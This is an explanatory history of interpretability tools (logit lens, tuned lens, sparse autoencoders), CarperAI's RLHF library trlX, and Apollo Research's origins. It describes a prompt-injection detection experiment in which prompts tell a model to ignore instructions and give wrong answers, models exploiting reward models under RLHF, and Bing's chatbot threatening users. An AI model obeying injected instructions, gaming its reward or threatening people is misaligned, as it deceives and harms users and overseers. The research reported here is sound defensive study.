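Anyone can download Pythia, but its weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and researchers need tools to make sense of them. Volunteers on EleutherAI's server helped develop two kinds. The logit lens and its successor, the tuned lens, show what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into features that a person may be able to name. A pseudonymous blogger invented the logit lens, and researchers at Conjecture tried sparse autoencoders before the volunteers did.

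### The logit lens

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its input. In the largest version of GPT-2, the list has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the list. After the last layer, the model uses a fixed table to convert the list into a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

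nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried making the conversion early, using the list as it stood after, say, the 12th layer. Nothing in the training requires the list to make sense at that point, but it usually did. The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense. Later ones tended to produce a word of roughly the right kind, and then better guesses.

The lens shows what the model is going to predict, whether or not it is right. One test passage was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", GPT-2's early prediction was "oreceptor", which later layers correctly changed to "oregressive". After "model with 175", a middle layer predicted "million" and the final layer predicted a comma, although the next word in the paper is "billion".

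nostalgebraist thought the method worked because each layer only adds to what it receives, so neighbouring layers have little reason to encode information differently. Training also penalises large weights, which encourages a model to spread a calculation over many small steps.

The lens misses some information. In one example, the text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but it became the top guess only in the last few layers. The model must have carried the information through the earlier layers in a form that the lens did not show as a prediction. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method is only one way of looking at the activations.

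Conjecture's researchers soon found another use for the method. In a short 2022 study of weight matrices, Millidge and Black applied the conversion table to the weights themselves to see which words they corresponded to.

### A correction for every layer

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens worked much less well on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models. Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Biderman began working on a better version in early 2022. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, the project stalled because Ostrovsky started a company and the others were busy, and Nora Belrose later took it over and finished it.

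*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes two faults in the logit lens. First, a model's later layers may add roughly the same amount to one of its internal values whatever the text is. The logit lens leaves this amount out, so its guesses are always wrong in the same direction. Second, layers can encode the same information in different ways, and a table made for the last layer then gives wrong results for an earlier one.

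The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. If *h* is the list of numbers after a given layer, the two methods are:

- logit lens: convert(*h*)
- tuned lens: convert(*Ah* + *b*)

Here *b* is a list of constants that approximates what the later layers usually add, and *A* is a grid of numbers that translates the layer's encoding into the last layer's. The researchers keep the model fixed and adjust only *A* and *b* until the early guess matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. They don't train the lens to predict the true next token, because it might then learn things about language that the model had not computed by that layer. Training lenses for every layer of a model takes less than an hour on eight GPUs.

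Belrose and colleagues measured the improvement by averaging each lens's predictions over a large amount of text and checking whether it favoured certain tokens more than the final layer did. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and the tuned lens removed most of that error. At an error of 4 bits, a lens typically gives a token about a sixteenth of the probability that the final layer gives it. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia's 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

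The tuned lens also predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer of every Pythia model tested and of GPT-NeoX-20B. The size of the gain depends on the model and the layer. On one passage, the tuned lens gave intelligible guesses for GPT-Neo before layer 21, while the logit lens gave none.

A trained lens might still rely on patterns that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested this by finding the directions in one layer's activations that mattered most to the lens, erasing them one at a time, and measuring how much the model's output changed. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. They found no direction that mattered a lot to the lens and little to the model.

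### Catching a hijacked prompt

Belrose and colleagues also tried using the lens to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make a model misbehave. They gave Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions, some followed by an order to ignore all other instructions and print a wrong answer. They recorded how the probability of each answer changed from layer to layer and used a standard program, trained only on normal prompts, to flag unusual patterns.

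The table gives results for four of the nine sets of questions. A detection score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The baseline is a simpler method that measures how far the middle layer's activations are from their usual values.

| Questions | Model's accuracy, normal → attacked | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67% → 0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
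| SST-2 | 83% → 49% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44% → 25% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 96% → 63% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens usually did better than the logit lens, sometimes by a lot. But the baseline matched or beat the tuned lens on almost every dataset, and the tuned lens was clearly better only on ARC-Challenge. These results are reasonable evidence that a model's intermediate predictions contain useful information, but they give little support for using those predictions to detect problems.

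In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues used Pythia's checkpoints to find the point in training after which the model's answer to each question stopped changing. They also found the layer after which the finished model's guess stopped changing. Questions that took longer to learn also tended to need more layers, and this connection was clearer with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tests.

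The lenses took little effort to use because the team published ready-made ones for popular models. A lens made for one model also works on closely related models. One trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B did nearly as well on Vicuna, a chatbot based on it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. Writers on LessWrong were still linking to nostalgebraist's post on the original method in July 2026.

### The Evaluation Harness

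Belrose and colleagues ran the prompt injection tests with another EleutherAI tool, the LM Evaluation Harness, whose first listed author is Leo Gao. The harness fixes the questions, prompt wording and scoring rule for each standard test, so anyone can run the same test on a different model.

The GPT-NeoX-20B team had already seen how much the scoring rule could change MMLU results. For example, the answer to one anatomy question is option C, "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk". A model that knows some anatomy but is bad at matching answers to letters will do much better if the rule compares the written answers instead of the letters.

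The harness can't settle which rule measures knowledge better. It does let researchers see which one produced a score, and run it again.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A lens translates activations into predictions about the next word. Researchers also want to know which features a model has detected along the way, such as a legal topic or an unclosed bracket. Superposition makes this difficult because the features overlap.

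Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model needs three features. It can give each feature its own direction, spaced evenly like the blades of a three-bladed propeller:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only one feature is active at a time, the two neurons are enough to identify it. If all three are equally active, they cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Most features of language are probably sparse. For example, a feature for law would be inactive in most sentences because they have nothing to do with law.

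A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the neurons. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which usually has many more units than the layer under study has neurons. It reads the activations, *x*, and computes how active each feature is. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to produce a copy of *x*. Training adjusts the directions and the rest of the network to reduce this loss:

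loss = (squared difference between *x* and the copy) + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Suppose the neurons' activations are (2, 0), λ is 1, and the autoencoder already has the three directions above.

| Activations of features 1, 2, 3 | Copy | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
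|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The top two rows both copy the neurons perfectly, so without the penalty they would have the same loss. The penalty favours the explanation that uses one feature, but it also makes the autoencoder underestimate activations. The loss is lowest when it reports an activation of 1.5 for a true value of 2. A reader of Conjecture's work pointed out this shrinkage with the same numbers.

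### Conjecture tries it on fake data

Mathematicians and neuroscientists had used sparse coding for decades, and a 2021 study had applied a version of it to a language model. Interest grew after Anthropic published a paper on superposition in 2022. That December, Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture reported in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) that the very simple network described above might be enough. They assumed that directions were the right thing to look for, which Conjecture's earlier polytope paper had questioned.

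Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers made artificial activations from features they had chosen. The data had twice as many features as dimensions, only a few features were active at a time, and some tended to occur together. After training an autoencoder on this data, the researchers looked for the learned direction closest to each true feature.

They had thought the autoencoder might copy the data well using the wrong features. But with a suitable penalty, it found nearly all the right ones. Penalties across almost a tenfold range worked, and the autoencoder still did well with up to eight times as many features as it needed.

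On a small real language model, the results were unclear. The team had no list of true features to compare with, so it used indirect signs of success. One was agreement between autoencoders of different sizes, on the theory that a set of features can be wrong in many ways but there is "only one way to be right", but the autoencoders often learned different features.

The team also published a tentative estimate that a model that works with lists of 256 numbers might have over 100,000 features. If so, studying the largest models this way could cost more than training them. Sharkey later regretted giving the number, because readers took it more seriously than he had intended, and he suspected the autoencoders simply needed more training.

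A few weeks earlier, Conjecture had decided to publish quick, unfinished reports like this one more often. Sharkey later estimated that the report brought research on the subject forward by 0.1 to 4 months.

### The server's part

Conjecture published the idea but kept its code private. In June 2023 Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham repeated the experiment on artificial data and posted their own code so others could build on it, as they explain in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Two weeks later they reported similar success with very small transformers. Sharkey answered their questions. He recalls that Riggs also found a mistake in the original design, which divided the penalty by the number of features and so made the right penalty harder to find.

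Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published their full study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in September 2023. They trained autoencoders on the 70-million- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models, using text from the Pile. Each autoencoder took less than an hour to train on one GPU.

To check whether the features made sense, the researchers used a procedure that OpenAI had developed for neurons. GPT-4 reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Scores varied among the first five features on one list. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored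 −0.11, which means that description was no help in predicting the feature's activity.

On average, the features scored higher than single neurons or directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers and almost gone by the last.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", copied some of the feature activations into the original run, and measured how close the output came to the output for the Vanessa version. They could get equally close by copying fewer features than with principal component analysis, a standard way of splitting up data. Separately, they found that removing a feature for apostrophes mainly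 made the model less likely to write the "s" that often follows one. These tests are stronger evidence than the descriptions because they show that changing a feature changes the model's output.

The autoencoder's copies of the activations were still poor. When the team substituted them for the original activations in one layer of the smaller model, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The team also found no obvious best value for λ, which it took as a hint that activations may not have one correct set of features.

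Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Riggs all listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. The paper thanks CoreWeave for computing provided through EleutherAI, and Belrose, Biderman, Gao and Huebner for discussion or comments. The group discussed its work in a public channel on the server. Riggs (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work*, invited other researchers to join, and at least one reader replied that they would.

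The method came from Conjecture, and Sharkey supervised the project after moving to Apollo Research. Cunningham credited the MATS programme with a lot of help, and two of the others had grants from AI safety funders. The server gave the team equipment and a place to work, which a group without a laboratory would have struggled to find elsewhere.

### Anthropic's parallel work

On 4 October 2023, only weeks after Cunningham's paper, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published a much larger study, *Towards Monosemanticity*. They examined a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features. They used 8 billion sets of activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used for any one autoencoder. Both the transformer and the autoencoders were trained on the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset.

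Anthropic had first tried to build models without superposition, an option that Conjecture had also found attractive. Bricken and colleagues use a small example to explain why they gave up on it. In the example, a model has one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features are each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its prediction among three words, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and its loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even when superposition is impossible.

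Anthropic's 2022 paper prompted Conjecture's project. Trenton Bricken commented on Conjecture's report before it came out and later repeated its experiment on artificial data. Bricken and colleagues call their method similar to Sharkey's and mention Cunningham's paper, but describe that line of work as independent. One of Cunningham's co-authors wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, though he did not know how directly Anthropic had. The two teams were pleased to learn of each other's work, since each had in effect checked the other's result. Cunningham later became an author on Anthropic's own updates about training sparse autoencoders.

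### OpenAI scales it up

Leo Gao left EleutherAI's leadership for OpenAI in 2022 but still joined alignment discussions on the EleutherAI server. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features to GPT-4.

They replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK. The autoencoder keeps only the *k* most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the squared error. In the example with three features, choosing *k* = 1 would give feature 1 its true activation of 2, with no shrinkage. TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of trying different values of λ.

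Large autoencoders waste much of their capacity on dead features, which stop activating on any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, partly by training dead features to reconstruct part of the remaining error.

By one common measure, the GPT-4 autoencoder preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But that measure compares it with setting all the activations to zero, which ruins the model, so even a poor autoencoder scores high. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the loss in terms of training compute. When GPT-4 had to use the autoencoder's copy of its activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also found that many of the features, especially in GPT-4, still had no single clear meaning.

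Gao and colleagues thank Sharkey, Cunningham, Riggs and Bricken for discussions. They do not mention the server, so the only visible sign of its influence on this paper is the involvement of people who had worked there. OpenAI released the code, a set of autoencoders for the small version of GPT-2, and a website for browsing GPT-4's features. It kept GPT-4's weights private, so outsiders could look at those features but not repeat the experiment.

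### Labelling millions of features

Looking at 16 million features for one minute each would take about 30 years without a break, so researchers need software to describe them. OpenAI's procedure worked, but it was expensive and depended on the company's own models.

In 2024 EleutherAI released an open version that can use any language model to write and test the descriptions. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Open models wrote reasonable descriptions, though somewhat worse than Claude's.

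A description of a feature can score well and still be poor. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" can score well because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but it also covers many in which the feature is inactive.

### Are the features real?

Conjecture had expected that separately trained autoencoders would agree once they found a model's true features. At EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting weights. Two autoencoders trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in three language models and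 with several types of autoencoder.

TopK autoencoders copied a model's activations more accurately than the older kind, but their features varied more from one training run to the next, even with the same number of active features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of what the model uses.

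*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that autoencoders scored about as well on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, as on trained ones. One possible reason is that similar words produce similar activations even in a random network, so an autoencoder can find a feature for apostrophes that the model never learned. High scores for descriptions are therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of what a model has learned. Changing a feature and observing the effect on the output, as in the experiment with Alice and Bob, gives more convincing evidence.

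Practical results have also been disappointing. After Anthropic applied the method to one of its commercial models in 2024, a researcher from the team behind Cunningham's paper complained in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method could not reliably find a particular feature. He also objected to names such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". He estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that this name fitted less than 10% of the times the feature was active.

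Sharkey listed further problems in his own review of the Conjecture report. He suspected that the features were too fine-grained and not the most important ones in the network, and noted that a list of features does not explain how they interact. At Apollo he later worked on splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations, and he led the 2025 review of the field's open problems.

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that the failures mostly come from using them for the wrong job. A company that wants to detect requests for help with a crime already knows what it is looking for. It can train a simple classifier on examples, and an autoencoder may well do worse. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, such as when an auditor wants to find unexpected patterns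 that a model has learned. The auditor can then test each pattern the autoencoder finds by other means, so it matters less that another autoencoder would have produced a different list.

Repeatability was still a problem in October 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* argued that an autoencoder can work well without having reproducible features. Cunningham and colleagues had hoped that sparse autoencoders would be a step towards a complete list of a model's features, which could guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone. The lack of repeatability makes that guarantee look remote, because two autoencoders that share less than a third of their features cannot both provide a complete list.

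## Could CarperAI reproduce RLHF outside the frontier labs?

CarperAI reproduced RLHF, a method for changing how a model behaves, but apparently never released the large open model it had promised. By early 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had each used RLHF on large models, but few people outside the big companies were doing so, and they had no good software for it. Louis Castricato started CarperAI that spring to fill the gap. His group repeated one OpenAI experiment and one Anthropic experiment with models of up to 20 billion parameters.

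### How RLHF works

A base model only continues text, so it may well answer a question with a list of more questions. Developers usually correct this in three stages.

First they train the model on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then they show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use thousands of these choices to train a second network, the reward model. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives a single number. Its training loss for each pair is:

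loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

The function σ turns the difference into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the answer people chose a score of 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, which gives a 73% chance that people prefer that answer, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the order people chose.

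In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model optimized too strongly for its scores will produce useless answers that score well. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Paul Christiano's story about a model OpenAI trained to produce positive text, which ended up answering every prompt with a description of a wedding party.

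Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

goal = average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence term for one answer is the logarithm of how many times more probable that answer has become since RLHF training began. Its average over the answers the model now gives is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose someone asks about train times, and the reward model scores a reply about a wedding slightly higher than a sensible one.

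| Answer | Reward | Times more probable than at the start | Result if β = 0.005 | Result if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train times | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| Wedding party | 3 | 1,000,000 | 2.93 | 1.62 |

The wedding still wins with the weak penalty but loses with the stronger one, because the model had to change so much to produce it. If β were much larger than either, the model would hardly change. The right value depends on the size of the rewards, and published settings vary. CarperAI mostly used 0.005, while sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) starts at 0.05 and sets a target for the divergence.

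### From a Discord channel to a lab

In late 2021, Castricato finished a preference-learning project on EleutherAI's server and began to find a single channel too confining. He had already tried reinforcement learning on language models that year. In a 2024 Interconnects interview, *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, he recalled that the existing open library, TRL, was buggy and that its developer had abandoned it.

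He and Alex Havrilla copied TRL's code, intending only to add support for DeepSpeed, a Microsoft tool for training large models. They planned to contribute the change back to TRL and had no plans to start an organisation. But they concluded that engineers would only want to use the software if it was completely rewritten, so they rewrote it with EleutherAI's own GPUs in mind. The result was trlX, and the project became CarperAI.

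EleutherAI reported that within eight months CarperAI had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, took CarperAI in soon after it began. Humanloop, one of its partners, called CarperAI a subsidiary of Stability AI, but CarperAI announced itself as the newest lab within EleutherAI. Besides trlX, CarperAI released OpenELM, a library that uses language models to propose changes in an evolutionary search for better programs.

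In October 2022, a week after releasing trlX, CarperAI announced that it would train and release an open counterpart to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. EleutherAI and the start-up Multi would train the underlying model, using the near-ideal ratio of text to parameters that GPT-NeoX-20B had reached by accident. Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect human feedback, and Hugging Face would host the result. The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3* described the goal as a model at the level of GPT-3.

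CarperAI argued that RLHF greatly reduces the risk of false or offensive output and makes a model more useful. It also cited OpenAI's finding that people preferred the output of an RLHF model to that of a model 100 times larger trained without human feedback.

### Fitting three models into memory

*trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) describes the finished library. The library's main algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. PPO compares each answer's reward with the expected reward, makes better-than-expected answers more probable, and limits how much one update can change the model.

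PPO needs a lot of memory because the computer has to hold the model in training, a copy of the starting model to compute the penalty, and a reward model of similar size. For three 20-billion-parameter models, the weights alone take about 120 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the largest GPUs that CarperAI used had 80 gigabytes of memory. PPO is also slow because the model has to generate new answers throughout training, which can take ten times as long as learning from them.

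trlX offered two ways to save memory. One froze the lower layers, so that the model in training and its starting copy could share them. On a simple test of writing positive text, Havrilla and colleagues could freeze about half the layers without lowering the best reward. The other method, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, that meant training 0.03% as many numbers and using a third of the memory. With both methods, a medium-sized model could fit on a single consumer GPU.

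trlX split the largest models across many GPUs. The library could handle more than 70 billion parameters this way, though the published replications stop at 20 billion.

Users could also avoid PPO by using implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns from a fixed collection of answers that people have already judged. It estimates how much each possible next token would add to the eventual reward and shifts the model's predictions accordingly. CarperAI gave every preferred answer +1 and every rejected one −1, so training needed no reward model and no new answers. To the researchers' surprise, this worked better than using a reward model's scores, probably because the reward model sometimes scored the rejected answer higher. With LoRA, ILQL brought GPT-NeoX-20B to its best reward in 28 minutes on 16 GPUs, compared with 156 minutes on 32 GPUs without LoRA.

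### Two experiments repeated

CarperAI first repeated OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. It used OpenAI's public data, which consisted of about 130,000 posts with summaries and more than 92,000 pairs of summaries that people had compared. It fine-tuned four sizes of model on the summaries, trained a reward model from GPT-J, and then applied PPO. Human judges compared each PPO model with the supervised model of the same size. At 6 and 20 billion parameters, they preferred the PPO model's summaries more than 70% of the time. ILQL did slightly worse, and its summaries were noticeably shorter.

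PPO lowered the summaries' scores on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial that repeats the experiment with trlX, explains that this is not a concern because people often prefer a summary that uses different words. OpenAI's original models had shown the same drop.

For the second experiment, CarperAI used Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. The best reward model agreed with the human choice 72% of the time, compared with 64% for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which CarperAI tried as a judge. At every size from 160 million to 20 billion parameters, judges preferred the PPO model to the supervised one at least 60% of the time, and ILQL also reached 60%.

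Havrilla and colleagues describe these rates as comparable to the original ones. The rates are less comparable than that suggests, because Havrilla's team compared each model with a baseline of its own size and the earlier papers did not. The results still show that RLHF improved the models, including small ones.

CarperAI also produced a new finding about the alignment tax, the drop in standard test scores that researchers had often seen after RLHF. It ran PPO with and without the supervised stage to find out whether PPO or the supervised stage caused the drop. The table gives the models' average scores on six tests, including trivia and school science.

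| Training | Pythia, 6.9 billion | GPT-NeoX, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 48% |
| Supervised examples only | 33% | 38% |
| Supervised examples, then PPO | 34% | 38% |
| PPO only | 42% | 47% |
| ILQL | 40% | 48% |

Nearly all of the loss came from the supervised stage, and much of it was on a single trivia test, where the larger model's score fell from 26% to 4%. The model may therefore have picked up a conversational style that is marked wrong on the test, rather than forgotten the facts. Skipping the supervised stage doesn't work in general, because the smaller models could not learn from PPO without it.

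### What went wrong in practice

PPO was fragile. If CarperAI trained for too long or set the penalty too low, the model learned to exploit the reward model. The team needed large batches and small updates, and had to stop each run before this happened. Castricato thought early stopping was the main difference between a good PPO library and a bad one. His recipe was to start 300 runs, stop 99% of them, often after three or four updates, and keep the few that looked promising. Graduate students don't have the thousands of GPUs that let a company work this way.

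Above 20 billion parameters, the problems were mostly engineering ones. A 70-billion-parameter model needed about 100 GPUs. One program generated answers and another trained the model, so the team had to keep copying the updated weights between them. Castricato said the team never found a very effective way to do this. He recalled that about 80% of the processing time went to work on CPUs while the GPUs sat idle.

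Interest in trlX surged after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. CarperAI had designed the library for companies with perhaps a thousand GPUs and their own engineers. Most of the newcomers were bloggers who wanted help with a 400-million-parameter model, while Castricato was busy with one a hundred times larger.

### StableVicuna and the missing model

On 28 April 2023 Stability AI released StableVicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, and called it the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. Duy Phung of CarperAI trained it with trlX. He started from Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA, and went through all three stages of RLHF. The reward model learned from more than 500,000 human preferences, most of them from Reddit-style question forums or from Anthropic's conversations.

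StableVicuna showed that a small team could run the whole RLHF process on public data and produce a working chatbot. But the team still depended heavily on large companies. Meta had made the base model, and Stability AI could publish only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to apply to Meta for the originals. Two of the three collections of example answers came from OpenAI's models.

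StableVicuna was a different model from the one CarperAI had announced the previous October, which was to be trained from scratch with newly collected feedback and seems never to have come out. Six months after that announcement, Stability AI was still complaining about the lack of open models with both instruction training and RLHF, and it presented StableVicuna as the first large one. By then ChatGPT had also raised the standard for open competitors.

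CarperAI seems to have faded away without a formal end. Castricato left in the summer of 2023 and went back to EleutherAI, saying he missed being an engineer. He later founded Synth Labs, a company that builds tools for aligning models and works closely with EleutherAI. Havrilla was at Georgia Tech when the trlX paper appeared in December 2023, and other authors listed Stability AI as a second affiliation.

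Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024 after investors revolted and many staff left (Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*). Scotti, Stability's former head of brain research, writes in the memoir *Leaving Stability* that the company's support for open science had "come and gone".

### What people use now

Hugging Face revived TRL, the library that Castricato had found abandoned. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls it one of the most widely used libraries for further training of pretrained models and lists trlX among the other common choices. Companies with very large models moved to tools built for larger scale. Nvidia's *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) praised TRL, trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat as starting points, but its own toolkit was meant to run on more than a thousand GPUs.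 Developers now have many open-source frameworks to choose from, and *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) compares seven of them.

Many open projects also replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a reward model or have the model write new answers during training. DPO takes pairs of answers that people have judged and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the starting model. Castricato thought it gave most of PPO's benefit for a small fraction of the computing, and noted that people could run it on gaming GPUs. He believed ILQL would have taken DPO's place if ILQL had appeared a week after ChatGPT, although he admitted that DPO is simpler.

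TRL also supports GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning method. GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a separate network to predict the reward.

### Does spreading RLHF help alignment?

CarperAI presented safety and usefulness as benefits of RLHF. People in AI safety disagree about whether the added usefulness cancels out the safety benefit.

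Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built the simple solution and seen where it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a model that learns from human evaluations. He thought companies would have adopted RLHF eventually, and guessed that his work on it and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. But he rejected the idea that any improvement to RLHF counts as alignment research.

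Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought RLHF had done much more to speed up AI. He considered it almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought ChatGPT's success had added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had spread because it was free and easy to use and because the underlying model had improved. He expected supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

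Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened and insulted users in early 2023. Relying on another writer's guess, he believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he took its behaviour as a sign that supervised training alone could not produce a product fit to sell.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than about the principle. Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total of that size. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the extra money did several times more harm than the average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI.

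CarperAI's experiments are relevant to this argument because they compared supervised training with and without PPO on the same models. Judges preferred the PPO version about 60–70% of the time, which fits Christiano's description of the effect as real but modest. However, the judges compared single answers from fairly weak models, so the results don't measure how often a chatbot would embarrass the company selling it.

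That risk matters a great deal to customers. Castricato said in 2024 that when companies talk about alignment, they mean a model that serves their business goals, follows the law and doesn't cause a public relations disaster. CarperAI built trlX for companies like these, and released it after the leading laboratories already had their own RLHF systems, so it was more likely to help other firms catch up than to advance the frontier. It also let researchers change one stage of training at a time and see what happened, which they could not do with ChatGPT. CarperAI did this with the alignment tax.

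## What did Apollo Research carry over from Conjecture?

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, took three of its eight founding members from Conjecture, along with a line of interpretability research. Its chief executive and the people who ran its tests came from elsewhere. By June 2025 the last of the founders from Conjecture had left for Goodfire, an interpretability company, where they continued the research.

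### Who came from Conjecture

Seven people signed the launch post of 30 May 2023, *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023). Beren Millidge signed under his username, "beren". The post also lists Chris Akin, who did not sign it, as a starting member. The table compares all eight with the author list of Conjecture's polytope paper.

| Starting member | Role at the launch | Polytope author? | What happened next |
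|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive | No | Still chief executive |
| Beren Millidge | None listed | Yes | Left early, on good terms |
| Lee Sharkey | Research and strategy lead | Yes | Goodfire |
| Chris Akin | Chief operating officer | No | Still in the same job |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Research scientist | No | Goodfire |
| Dan Braun | Lead engineer | Yes | Goodfire |
| Mikita Balesni | Research scientist | No | OpenAI |
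| Jérémy Scheurer | Research scientist | No | Still at Apollo |

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had also written Conjecture's 2022 report on sparse autoencoders, so Apollo began with everyone who wrote it. Nothing connects the other five to Conjecture, although someone could have worked there without being named on a paper.

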